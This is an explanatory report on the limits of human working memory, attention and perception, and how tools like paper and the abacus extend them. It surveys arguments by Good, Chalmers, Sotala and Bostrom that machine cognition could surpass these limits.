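# Human Limits of Perception, Tools and Working Memory, and Whether Machine Cognition Could Exceed Them

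## What is the argument that machines could reason past human limits?

People perceive the world through their senses, keep only a few things in mind at once, and rely on writing, instruments and computers to do more. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a machine would not have to think this way, and could therefore reach conclusions that people cannot. Part of this claim can be tested, since psychologists can measure how much people hold in mind and engineers can measure what a machine gains from more memory. Part of it depends on what "cannot" means, and on whether the people being compared with the machine work alone and unaided, with a desk and a computer, or with a laboratory of colleagues.

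### The terms

Working memory is the small store that holds information in mind while a person uses it, such as the digit to carry in a sum. Psychologists measure its contents in chunks, which are units that a person remembers as one item. How much fits into a chunk depends on what the person already knows. The word "elephant" is one chunk to a reader of English, but eight separate shapes to someone who has never seen the alphabet. Similarly, a strong chess player takes in a group of pieces as one pattern, while a beginner has to remember them one by one.

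A machine that reasons better than an unaided person, who uses only the brain, may have no advantage over an equipped person, who also uses external tools, or over an organised group of equipped people. An external tool is anything outside the brain that stores, shows or transforms information, such as paper, software or an ordinary computer.

Limits also come in two kinds. A ceiling in practice comes from the time, effort or cost of a task, while a ceiling in principle would remain even with unlimited time and external storage. Hardly anyone can multiply two fifty-digit numbers in their head, but on paper the school method takes about 2,500 single-digit products and some addition, which a person could finish in an afternoon. Multiplying two million-digit numbers the same way would take a trillion such products, or about 30,000 years at one a second. This is a very firm ceiling in practice,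 but not one in principle, because a person can understand every step.

Most of the machines in this debate today are language models. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can then answer questions, write programs or work through a proof. It handles text as tokens, which are short strings, often a common word or a piece of a rare one. Its context window is the text or other data it can use at one time. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that many current models rely on very large context windows or on retrieving outside information to make up for having no lasting memory.

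Even if the context window is treated as a model's working memory, its length in tokens can't be compared directly with the few chunks that a person can hold, since a token may be three letters and a chunk may be a whole chess pattern. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly calls it misleading to compare human working memory directly with a computer's RAM, the fast memory that holds running programs. He still thinks it clear that machines could have larger working memories than people do. The passage also appears as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

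### The steps

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. People reason through perception, a small working memory and external tools. (Empirical.)
2. Each step through these channels costs time and can lose information. (Empirical.)
3. A machine need not work this way. It could keep much more material inside the system and operate on it by direct computation, which means carrying out an operation without writing it out, perceiving it again or calling a separate tool. (Conceptual as a claim about possible machines, empirical as a claim about existing ones.)
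4. Some results are out of reach for anyone who has to work under the conditions in steps 1 and 2. (Empirical for a ceiling in practice, largely conceptual for a ceiling in principle.)
5. So machines could pass limits that bind people. (This follows from steps 3 and 4.)

The second step describes a familiar problem. A lawyer who checks a clause against a definition forty pages earlier has to find the page, read the definition, remember its wording and turn back, and by then has forgotten part of the clause. The size of such losses is a question for experiments. It is easy to accept that the third step holds for some machine, but much less obvious that it holds for language models, which, like people, write out intermediate steps and use separate programs.

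The argument depends most on its fourth step, which is also the easiest to leave out. Without it the conclusion does not follow, because a thinker working through a slow channel that loses information may still reach the same result, given time to go back and check. Bostrom suggests that a larger working memory might let a digital mind "intuitively grasp complex relationships that humans can only fumblingly handle via plodding calculation". This implies that people can handle those relationships, however clumsily, so it supports a limit in practice but not the stronger claim of a limit in principle. François Chollet, an AI researcher, would go further and say that tools already give people the same advantages.

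### Where the argument comes from

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an argument with premises that can be disputed separately. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++, unless a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention stops this.

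The last premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is δ times as capable as the one before, then after n generations capacity is δⁿ times the starting level, and a hundredfold rise takes log 100 / log δ generations, or 49 if each gain is 10 per cent. Chalmers also considers the objection that returns could diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Capacity would then rise by only about 21 per cent in total, even over endless generations. Whether an explosion happens therefore depends on the returns to design, which nobody could measure in 2010.

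Working memory plays no part in this reasoning. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to the limits that physics and computation impose, and says it would be surprising if evolution had come near an upper bound so recently. That seems right, but the argument rests on the absence of any reason to expect a limit at the human level, and it does not identify which human limits a machine would escape. He comes closer to identifying them when he discusses people who extend their minds with technology. He expects the speed of biological processing, and perhaps the architecture of the brain, to limit such a system as long as it keeps a biological core.

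Chalmers sets the human baseline at current standards and stipulates that technologically extended minds count as artificial, so a person with good enough tools would count as AI+. Under this convention, if people with tools outperformed people without them, that would count as machines outperforming humans. This is harmless for his purposes, but it doesn't help answer whether a machine could outdo a person with tools.

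*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) emphasizes memory and speed. Sotala defines a digital mind as any mind that runs on a computer, whether it began as a copy of a human brain or as a program. He sorts the possible advantages of digital minds into four categories: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps.

Hardware is the category closest to the argument in steps. A mind that ran only 10 per cent faster than a person would gain more than a month of thinking in a year. Adding parallel processors helps less with speed, because some operations must wait for the results of others, but Sotala suggests that it could provide "something like a greater working memory equivalent", with more trains of thought under way at once and more considerations in each decision. His support for this is thin, because he notes only that brain size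 seems to correlate with intelligence in rats, in humans and across species, which does not establish what adding processors to a machine would do.

Sotala's category of self-improvement includes a digital mind's ability to rewrite its own methods. Better algorithms can matter more than better hardware. On one production-planning benchmark, performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with hardware contributing a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. A digital mind might also design new senses for itself. Sotala cites the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive two differently written programs as the same piece of code, much as human vision perceives a blue object as blue under changing light. Similarly, Bostrom argues that people see without effort because they have dedicated neural machinery for it,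 but must rely on "clunky general-purpose cognition" for engineering or business strategy. The advantage of specialized senses is separate from that of a larger store, and it bears on the perceptual part of step 1 because it concerns what a thinker can take in at a glance.

The co-operative advantages of machine minds are copying, shared goals, fast communication and the transfer of skills from one mind to another. Human handicaps are mostly biases, and some of these seem to be shortcuts that a brain with limited computing power has to take. For example, when asked how much a company will have grown in five years, people tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far.

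Sotala compares digital minds with human organisations only briefly. People who join together gain something like parallel power but not serial speed, and large organisations lose efficiency as they grow and are prone to capture by smaller interest groups within them. He also reports Bach's (2010) opposing view that corporations, universities and churches are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so artificial intelligence would increase their power but not change its kind. Sotala does not refute this, and he leaves open how far digital minds could realise any of the advantages he lists. Nearly all the advantages that do not depend directly on hardware require digital minds to be easy to modify, which they may not be.

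Bostrom's 2014 book shares much of this list and also divides superintelligence into three types. His earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of the book, summarises the three types. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot, but it is not necessarily faster at the tasks people can do.

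Greater speed and larger numbers of minds could both help machines get past practical limits on reasoning. The guide adds that companies and governments tend to be slower than their members, so a large collective may think well about next year's procedures but no faster than one employee about a shoplifter at the door. Higher-quality thinking seems the most likely way to exceed a limit in principle, but here too the guide says "in practice". It is a separate question whether a quality superintelligence could do anything that a fast enough human-like mind could not eventually do. The comparison with animals does not answer it, because no animal can follow written instructions with pencil and paper.

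### Against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could rise to the human level and pass it. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list and weigh them. For any formula that yields a score, there will be another, about as plausible, that yields a very different one. Human ability is also a poor yardstick because it is oddly uneven, and the weaknesses they mention include our very limited working memory. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, with errors that few humans would make.

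One attempt to build such a score supports them. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, divide human cognition into ten abilities, give each 10 per cent of the total, and put GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, at 57 per cent. The model earned all ten points for mathematics, four for working memory and none for storing new long-term memories. The working-memory score combines full marks for text, 50 per cent for tasks that mix the senses, 25 for vision and zero for sound, which come to 40 per cent with the weights that Hendrycks and colleagues chose. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives the plain average of these four results as 43.8 and their geometric mean, which falls sharply if any result is very low, as 1.9. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, but the gap between 43.8 and 1.9 comes from the choice of formula, and the same problem would affect a score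 for any model with uneven abilities.

The objection does not defeat the argument in steps. Chalmers anticipated it and gave a version that needs no measure of intelligence. His version requires only two capacities. The first, such as programming ability, can be compared between systems and used to increase itself. The second, such as a kind of reasoning, is one that matters and that rises when the first rises far enough. He regards it as an open question how closely the two are linked. Bostrom's definition also survives in a sense, because a machine that beat people at practically every task would rank above them under almost any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely as long as machines and brains differ in architecture, but their forecast does not follow from the fact that intelligence has many dimensions.

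The objection does rule out inferring a greater mind in general from a larger memory or a faster processor. Any comparison has to go task by task and specify which humans the machine is compared with on each task.

### The long-term stakes

In the short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), Bostrom writes that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization". If so, machines that thought as people do, but faster and in greater numbers, would change a great deal. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes his calculation that a software copy of a human brain running a million times faster could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. People could in principle follow this work, but they would never have time to read most of it.

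Machines that reached results beyond human ability would pose a different problem, because people could not check those results even with more time. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls realising in 2023, as an OpenAI researcher, that machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" would arrive within a lifetime. That phrase covers both prospects, which *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates: a system may exceed human capabilities that people still recognise, or it may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Bostrom doubts that the difference between his three forms of superintelligence would last, because any one of them could eventually build the others. In his view, fast and numerous thinkers of our own kind might be only the first stage.

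## How narrow are human attention and working memory?

The claim that people think with a small working memory is based on seventy years of experiments measuring how many items a person can hold in mind, how many they can relate to one another at once, and how fast they turn perceptions into choices. People often quote the results as single numbers (seven items, four items, ten bits a second), which makes them look more comparable to a machine's specifications than they are.

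### Seven items or four

In his 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, the psychologist George Miller brought together two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a tone and had to say which of a fixed set it was. They rarely confused the tones in a set of four but often confused those in larger sets, and their answers never carried more than about 2.5 bits of information. A bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so 2.5 bits can distinguish about six tones. In the other, people heard a list and repeated it back in order, and most managed about seven items.

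The two limits look alike but work differently. In the memory experiments that Miller reviewed, people could repeat about nine binary digits, but only about five words drawn from a pool of 1,000. A binary digit carries one bit and such a word carries about ten, so people held about nine bits in one test and about fifty in the other. Miller concluded that the memory limit applies to the number of chunks, however much information each contains. He also reported that a colleague, Sidney Smith, learned a name for every possible group of five binary digits and could repeat about forty digits in a row by remembering the names.

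Nelson Cowan argued in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) that seven is too high an estimate, because people in these tests silently rehearse the list and group its items. He collected experiments that made rehearsal and grouping difficult by flashing many items at once, having people repeat an irrelevant word aloud, or stopping a list without warning so that nobody knew which items to rehearse. Adults in these experiments held between three and five chunks, and about four on average.

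In one common test of working memory, a person sees some coloured squares, then a blank screen, then the squares again, and says whether one particular square has changed colour. If the person holds k of the N squares in mind, the tested square is one of them with probability k/N, and the answer is then correct. Otherwise the person guesses "changed" with probability g. The rate of correct "changed" answers is therefore H = k/N + (1 − k/N)g, and the rate of false alarms is F = (1 − k/N)g. Subtracting F from H removes the guessing and gives k = N(H − F). Someone who sees eight squares, catches 70 per cent of the changes and wrongly reports a change 20 per cent of the time is holding 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4 squares in mind.

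This calculation assumes that a person either remembers a square or does not. Paul Bays and Masud Husain challenged that assumption in 2008 by measuring how precisely people remembered each item. Precision already fell when the number of items rose from one to two, as it would if people divided a single limited resource among the items. Psychologists still disagree about whether working memory has four places or one divisible resource, but in either case people do badly with more than a handful of items.

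### What a chunk can hold

People can fit much more into four chunks when they know the subject well. In a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, a chess master who looked at a position from a real game for five seconds could correctly place about sixteen pieces from memory, while a beginner could place about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master lost nearly all of this advantage. A better general memory would have helped with both kinds of position, so the advantage must have come from patterns the master already knew.

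Practice can extend memory span further. Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 on a student who raised his span for spoken digits from seven to 79 over about 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and turned groups of three or four digits into race times, which he then arranged into larger groups. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span dropped back to about six. The training had improved his chunking of digits without enlarging working memory itself.

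This reasoning can become circular, because a psychologist can always explain a span of ten by saying the person made chunks. Avoiding this requires separate evidence of where one chunk ends and the next begins. Chase and Simon used pauses, since their players put down several related pieces quickly and then waited before starting the next group. With that kind of evidence, "about four chunks" is a meaningful finding about how people remember, but it is a poor measure of information because it sets no limit on how much a chunk can contain.

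### Relating several things at once

Storing four items is easier than relating several items to one another at once, which is called composition. Someone can remember four prices and still be unable to see how they depend on one another. Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested composition in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005). They asked people used to reading data to interpret bar graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others.

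The simplest case has two variables. People may prefer fresh cake to frozen cake, and the preference may be stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake. To see this in a bar graph, a reader compares two differences, (fresh chocolate − frozen chocolate) and (fresh carrot − frozen carrot). With a third variable, such as icing, the reader must judge whether the gap between those two differences is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones. Each added variable adds another level of comparison and doubles the number of bars, from 8 for three variables to 16 for four and 32 for five. The reader has to consider all the variables together because the question is how they combine.

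Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three variables to four. With five variables, people did no better than chance. Halford and his colleagues concluded that four related variables are about the most that people can process at once. Because the graphs stayed in view, the difficulty was in relating the quantities, not remembering them.

The experiment found a limit on what people can see in a graph at a glance, not on what they can work out. Under Halford's own theory, people can work around the limit by splitting a problem into steps or compressing several variables into one. A driver can think of speed instead of keeping distance and time apart, but must separate them again to ask how a longer distance would affect the journey. A five-way interaction can also be calculated from 32 numbers by taking differences, then differences of those differences, and so on. This takes 16 +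 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 subtractions, which a person can do with a pencil.

### Ten bits a second

The third kind of measurement concerns speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, found that English carries only about one bit per character, because a reader can often guess the next letter. At five characters a word, the calculation is

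2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

This is an expert's rate. The average in a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers was 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024), or about 4 bits a second by the same calculation. Typists also depend on English being predictable. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, so a typist who kept up ten random letters a second would reach 47 bits a second, but typists slow down drastically when the text is random.

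The general definition is I = H(A) − H(A|C). H(A) is the entropy of a person's possible actions in the next second, which measures how uncertain an observer would be about what the person will do. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the task and everything the person has done so far. If the person makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero because the task determines the action. The task also determines which differences count as different actions, so in typing the choice of key matters but a millisecond's difference in timing is noise.

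Zheng and Meister argue that slow fingers are not the main reason for the low figure, citing tasks in which people take in information without having to move quickly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so learning which one it is takes 65 bits, and a record holder did so in 5.5 seconds. Competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which would be surprising if hand speed were the main limit. The table gives some of the rates that Zheng and Meister collected.

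| Task | What the estimate rests on | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a key when a lamp lights | Reaction times with two to ten lamps | about 5 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
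| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | Speech rate and information density | 39 |
| Recognising objects | Half-second views | 30–50 |

The figures differ by a factor of ten, and some are less certain than they look. Zheng and Meister put top Tetris players at about 7 bits a second, based on up to 36 placements per piece and three or four pieces a second. Those inputs would give 16 to 21 bits a second if every placement were equally likely. The figure for speech is probably too high, because it counts much of the redundancy of language as information. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how unpredictable a stimulus was and how long people saw it. From the resulting errors, they estimated the capacity for selecting and prioritising information at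 3 to 4 bits a second. "Between a few bits and a few dozen bits a second" would be a safer summary than "ten".

A tenfold spread is small compared with the gap between the rate at which people perform tasks and the capacity of their senses. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has six million of them, which gives about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹ and divide it by the 10 bits a second used in a task, which gives a ratio of 100 million that they call the sifting number. The ratio compares what the sensors could carry with what a task used, so its two sides are not quite alike. Neighbouring cones also receive much the same light, so adding up their capacities overstates how much a person could learn from a scene. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits a second.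 Using that figure makes the ratio ten times smaller, but no correction of this kind comes close to closing the gap.

### What the estimate leaves out

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the calculation ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He told The New York Times that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a comment in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The Brain Works at More than 10 Bits per Second*. The disagreement is narrower than that title suggests, because Sauerbrei had called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

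The original paper discusses unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning from what the eyes see. Its example is a set of experiments on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which partly reorganised their visual cortex. Lines normally appear at all angles across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees, and learning that fact takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. In *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister told Neith that a great deal of unconscious processing is possible in principle, but that he knew of no case in which someone had provably learned or responded much faster that way.

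Neither reply really answers the point about balance. A person who stumbles and stays upright has adjusted dozens of muscles within a fraction of a second, and two bits about stripes have no bearing on that. Whether this is a fast response depends on which outcomes the observer distinguishes. If the only outcomes are "fell" and "stayed up", the recovery carries at most one bit, however much computation it required.

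Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. A skilled Rubik's cube solver makes a few high-level decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn also involves grip, muscle coordination, touch and sight, but these serve a decision that the measure has already counted. On this view, 10 bits a second describes how fast people form and update their goals, while the spinal cord, the body and the surroundings handle the details of carrying them out.

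A further caution matters more for a report on reasoning: the measure counts how much information a person's choices convey and ignores how much thinking went into them. A chess player who has about thirty legal moves and thinks for ten minutes produces some 5 bits in 600 seconds, or less than 0.01 bits a second. That is roughly a thousandth of a typist's rate, but it doesn't show that the player is thinking a thousand times more slowly. A brain or a machine with a low output rate may still be computing a great deal. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an image-recognition network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and so reduces 1.2 million bits to 10.

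Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information at the estimated 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink is building brain implants because fingers are too slow. If the limit lies in the brain rather than the fingers, a faster connection will do little for a healthy user, and Zheng and Meister predict that Musk could communicate just as well by telephone. Jiang is more cautious, because all the existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings may therefore exist, and how fast it might be is an open empirical question.

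### Why the limits are so tight

The capacity of the senses does not explain why attention is so narrow. When two tasks arrive close together, people delay their response to the second until they have dealt with the first. At a party, they follow one conversation and lose the rest, even though their ears pick up all of them. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would be an enormous advantage. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits a second each would greatly narrow the gap between the information rates of thought and the senses.

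A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the cause. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that makes simple decisions much as monkeys do, and they note that the human prefrontal cortex contains enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. Neural noise doesn't explain it either, because single neurons can be very precise. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for limited resources, an explanation Meister called "almost comically unspecific" in an interview for The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, since nobody has identified the resource.

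Their preferred explanation is evolutionary. The earliest nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from danger. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it had no use for planning several routes at once. If human thought reuses this machinery to move through a space of ideas, it may have inherited the same restriction. People who compete at memorising cards often imagine placing them along a familiar walk, which fits this idea. The explanation is a plausible account of why people do one thing at a time, but it does not explain how the brain enforces the restriction or why working memory holds about four chunks rather than two or forty.

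Many psychologists explain the limited size of working memory by interference. Items in memory share features, and perhaps neurons, so each new one makes the others harder to tell apart. In 1964, Reuben Conrad and Audrey Hull showed that letters that sound alike, such as B, V and P, are harder to recall in order than letters that don't. People also tend to remember the right colour in the wrong place, which suggests that they have kept the features but lost the connections between them. Interference accounts well for these errors and for the gradual loss of precision that Bays and Husain measured. It doesn't predict a limit of four items, which would have to come from how much the brain's representations happen to overlap.

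Another explanation is that the number of combinations to check grows much faster than the number of items held in mind. Four items make six pairs, and eight make 28. If any group of two or more could matter, four items make 11 groups and eight make 247. A larger working memory might therefore be of little use to a thinker without time to check the combinations.

David Dirlam made a related argument precise in *Most Efficient Chunk Sizes* (1972). Suppose a person files many items in a hierarchy, with s entries at each level, and checks the entries at each level one at a time until they find the right one. This takes (s + 1)/2 checks per level on average, and N items need log N / log s levels. The average total number of checks is smallest when s is about 3.6, so the best whole numbers are three and four. For 4,096 items, groups of four need 15 checks on average, while groups of two or eight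 need 18 and groups of sixteen need more than 25.

The agreement with Cowan's four is striking, but I would not put much weight on it, and neither should a reader who wants a cause. -

Groups of eight require only three extra checks, so evolution would have only a small advantage to act on. The optimum also falls to about 2.7 if the person has to look through every entry at each level.

These explanations have different consequences for machines. An ordinary computer stores each item at its own address, so the items do not interfere with one another, but they could in a machine that stored them as overlapping patterns. The number of combinations grows just as fast for a machine as for a person, although a fast machine can check more of them. A restriction inherited from animals that hunted for food in the sea would not apply to a machine.

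### Does a small store help?

Some researchers have argued that these limits are partly a benefit. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Tom Griffiths attributes many distinctive features of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication. People have only one lifetime to learn in, so they have to learn from few examples. They have only one brain, so they break problems into parts and choose what to think about. They cannot copy what they know into another brain, so they rely on language, teaching and culture. Machines can train on more than a human lifetime of experience, use additional processors and share what they have learned by copying it, so Griffiths expects their intelligence to take a different form.

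This explains well why people think as they do, but it does not show that the limits improve their thinking. People can adapt well to a limit and still be better off without it.

Jeffrey Elman's *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993) offered more direct evidence of a benefit. He trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with relative clauses, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". At each word, the network received a copy of its previous internal state, which served as its memory. It failed when it had the full language and its full memory from the start, but succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded with the full language if he at first erased its memory after every three or four words and then lengthened the interval in stages. With a short memory, the network could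 learn only the simple regularities, which it then built on. Elman suggested that children's limited memory might help them learn language in the same way.

Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reached the opposite result in 1999, in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*. Their networks learned similar languages without starting small, and often learned less well when they started with simplified input. This disadvantage grew as the languages became more like English, with restrictions on which nouns could go with which verbs. Restricting the networks' memory at the start didn't clearly help either. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's networks had failed on the full language because he had set their initial connections to extremely small values. Networks of this kind also tend to learn short-range patterns before long-range ones even without a memory restriction.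 Simulations this small cannot settle how children learn, but they remove the main evidence that a learner needs to start with a small memory.

Adults with larger working memories tend to reason better. In 1990, Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal estimated working-memory capacity and reasoning ability from several tests each and found that the two correlated at between 0.8 and 0.9. This correlation does not establish that greater capacity causes better reasoning. Adults also differ from one another by only a few chunks, so we cannot infer from this result what a working memory a hundred times larger would do.

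## How do people reason with their senses and with tools?

People get around a small working memory mostly by putting part of a problem where they can see it. They can work out 68 × 47 = 3,196 in their heads, on paper or on an imagined abacus.

### One multiplication, three ways

Suppose someone hears the two numbers once and has to multiply them without writing anything down. A common method is to find 68 × 40, then 68 × 7, and add the results. With paper, the same person would probably use the school method, which deals with one pair of digits at a time. Someone trained on the soroban, a Japanese abacus, could imagine moving its beads. Each column has one bead worth five and four worth one, so it can show any digit from 0 to 9.

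| Step | Held in mind | Looked at | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the head** | | | |
| 68 × 40 = 2,720 | 68 and 47 | nothing | nothing |
| 60 × 7 = 420 | 68, 7 and 2,720 | nothing | nothing |
| 8 × 7 = 56, so 68 × 7 = 476 | 2,720, 420, 8 and 7 | nothing | nothing |
| 2,720 + 476 = 3,196 | 2,720 and 476 | nothing | nothing |
| **On paper** | | | |
| 8 × 7 = 56 | 5 to carry | 8 and 7 | 6 |
| 6 × 7 + 5 = 47 | the carried 5 | 6 and 7 | 47, completing 476 |
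| 8 × 4 = 32 | 3 to carry | 8 and 4 | 0 to shift the row, then 2 |
| 6 × 4 + 3 = 27 | the carried 3 | 6 and 4 | 27, completing 2,720 |
| Add the two rows | 1 to carry, once | one column at a time | 3,196 |
| **On an imagined abacus** | | | |
| 60 × 40 = 2,400 | 68, 47 and the beads | imagined beads only | nothing |
| Add 60 × 7 = 420 | 68, 47 and beads at 2,820 | imagined beads only | nothing |
| Add 8 × 40 = 320 | 68, 47 and beads at 3,140 | imagined beads only | nothing |
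| Add 8 × 7 = 56 | beads at 3,196 | imagined beads only | nothing |

The third step is the hardest to do mentally, because the person has to remember both 2,720 and 420 while working out 8 × 7. Anyone who forgets the 2,720 has to start again. Calculating 70 × 47 = 3,290 and subtracting 2 × 47 = 94 leaves less to remember. People who know such tricks can do harder sums with the same working memory.

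On paper, the person has to remember at most one carried digit and the current small product. The layout also simplifies the arithmetic. Starting the second row with a zero at the right lets the person multiply by 4 instead of 40, without thinking of 2,720 as a quantity. But the person has to look at the right digits and keep the columns straight. Someone who forgets to shift the second row will add 476 and 272 and get 748, even though every product was correct.

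The abacus user updates one running total with each new product instead of remembering separate partial results. This leaves much less to remember, but the user has to keep picturing the total.

### Seeing the structure of a formula

It would be natural to suppose that the eyes only deliver the symbols and that rules do the rest. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, tested this by changing the spacing in equations, which has no mathematical meaning. They asked students whether equations such as this one are always true:

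a + b × c + d = c + d × a + b

It isn't, because multiplication comes before addition, and b × c is not in general the same as d × a. But someone who added first would read it as (a + b) × (c + d) = (c + d) × (a + b) and accept it. Adding first would give the wrong answer in half of the test equations, as it does in this one. In the other half the order made no difference, so if odd spacing merely confused people, it would do as much harm there.

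Landy and Goldstone analysed the answers of 44 students. On equations where the order of operations mattered, the students were right 93.7 per cent of the time when the letters to be multiplied stood close together. When the letters to be added stood close together instead, accuracy fell by 38.7 points to about 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50. On the other equations the difference was only 2 points. All but one of the students did better on the order-dependent equations when the letters to be multiplied were close together, even though the instructions had reminded them of the rule and the computer marked each answer immediately.

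Drawing ovals around pairs of letters had a similar effect. So did replacing the letters with bracketed terms and putting terms of the same shape, such as (8/m) and (2/q), next to each other, although this effect was much weaker. The students answered quickly, averaging a little over two seconds in the spacing experiment, and would presumably have done better if they had stopped to write in brackets. They were also judging equations rather than calculating. In *Proximity and precedence in arithmetic* (2010), Landy and Goldstone had people work out sums such as 2 + 3 × 4, and found that they tended to deal first with the numbers standing closer together and to give larger answers when the whole expression was more widely spaced.

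These mistakes probably come from a habit of grouping symbols that stand close together. People who write formulas by hand tend to leave less space around a multiplication sign than around an addition sign, and in algebra they often drop the multiplication sign and write pq. Readers who group symbols this way therefore usually get the order of operations right without thinking about the rule.

### An abacus in the head

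Mental abacus users learn to calculate by picturing an abacus instead of using a physical one. A picture of a four-digit number on a soroban contains twenty beads, far more than anyone can keep in mind separately. Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, studied children in India who had learned the method and concluded that they divide the picture into columns, each treated as one unit with its own internal detail. Practised users seem able to picture only three or four columns at a time, which is close to the usual estimate of four chunks. The answer 3,196 fills four columns, so it is near that limit.

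Frank and Barner also found that practised users could calculate fairly well while distracted by language, which disrupted untrained people much more. This suggests that the users do exact arithmetic on a mental image rather than with number words. If so, they are using their perceptual systems even when they have nothing to look at.

Mental abacus training does not seem to enlarge working memory. In a trial by David Barner and colleagues, published in 2016 and reported by the British Psychological Society, some children gained more in arithmetic from learning mental abacus than from extra hours of ordinary lessons. Children who started with weak spatial and working memory did not make these exceptional gains. The researchers concluded that the method builds on abilities children already have and does not change their ability to picture and manipulate objects in working memory.

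### Why diagrams save work

Paper can also help people find things, as well as remember them. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, compared diagrams with lists of sentences that contain the same information. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could reconstruct either from the other, and computationally equivalent if they also make the same inferences quick and easy. A diagram and a written description can contain the same information but differ greatly in how much work a reader must do to use it.

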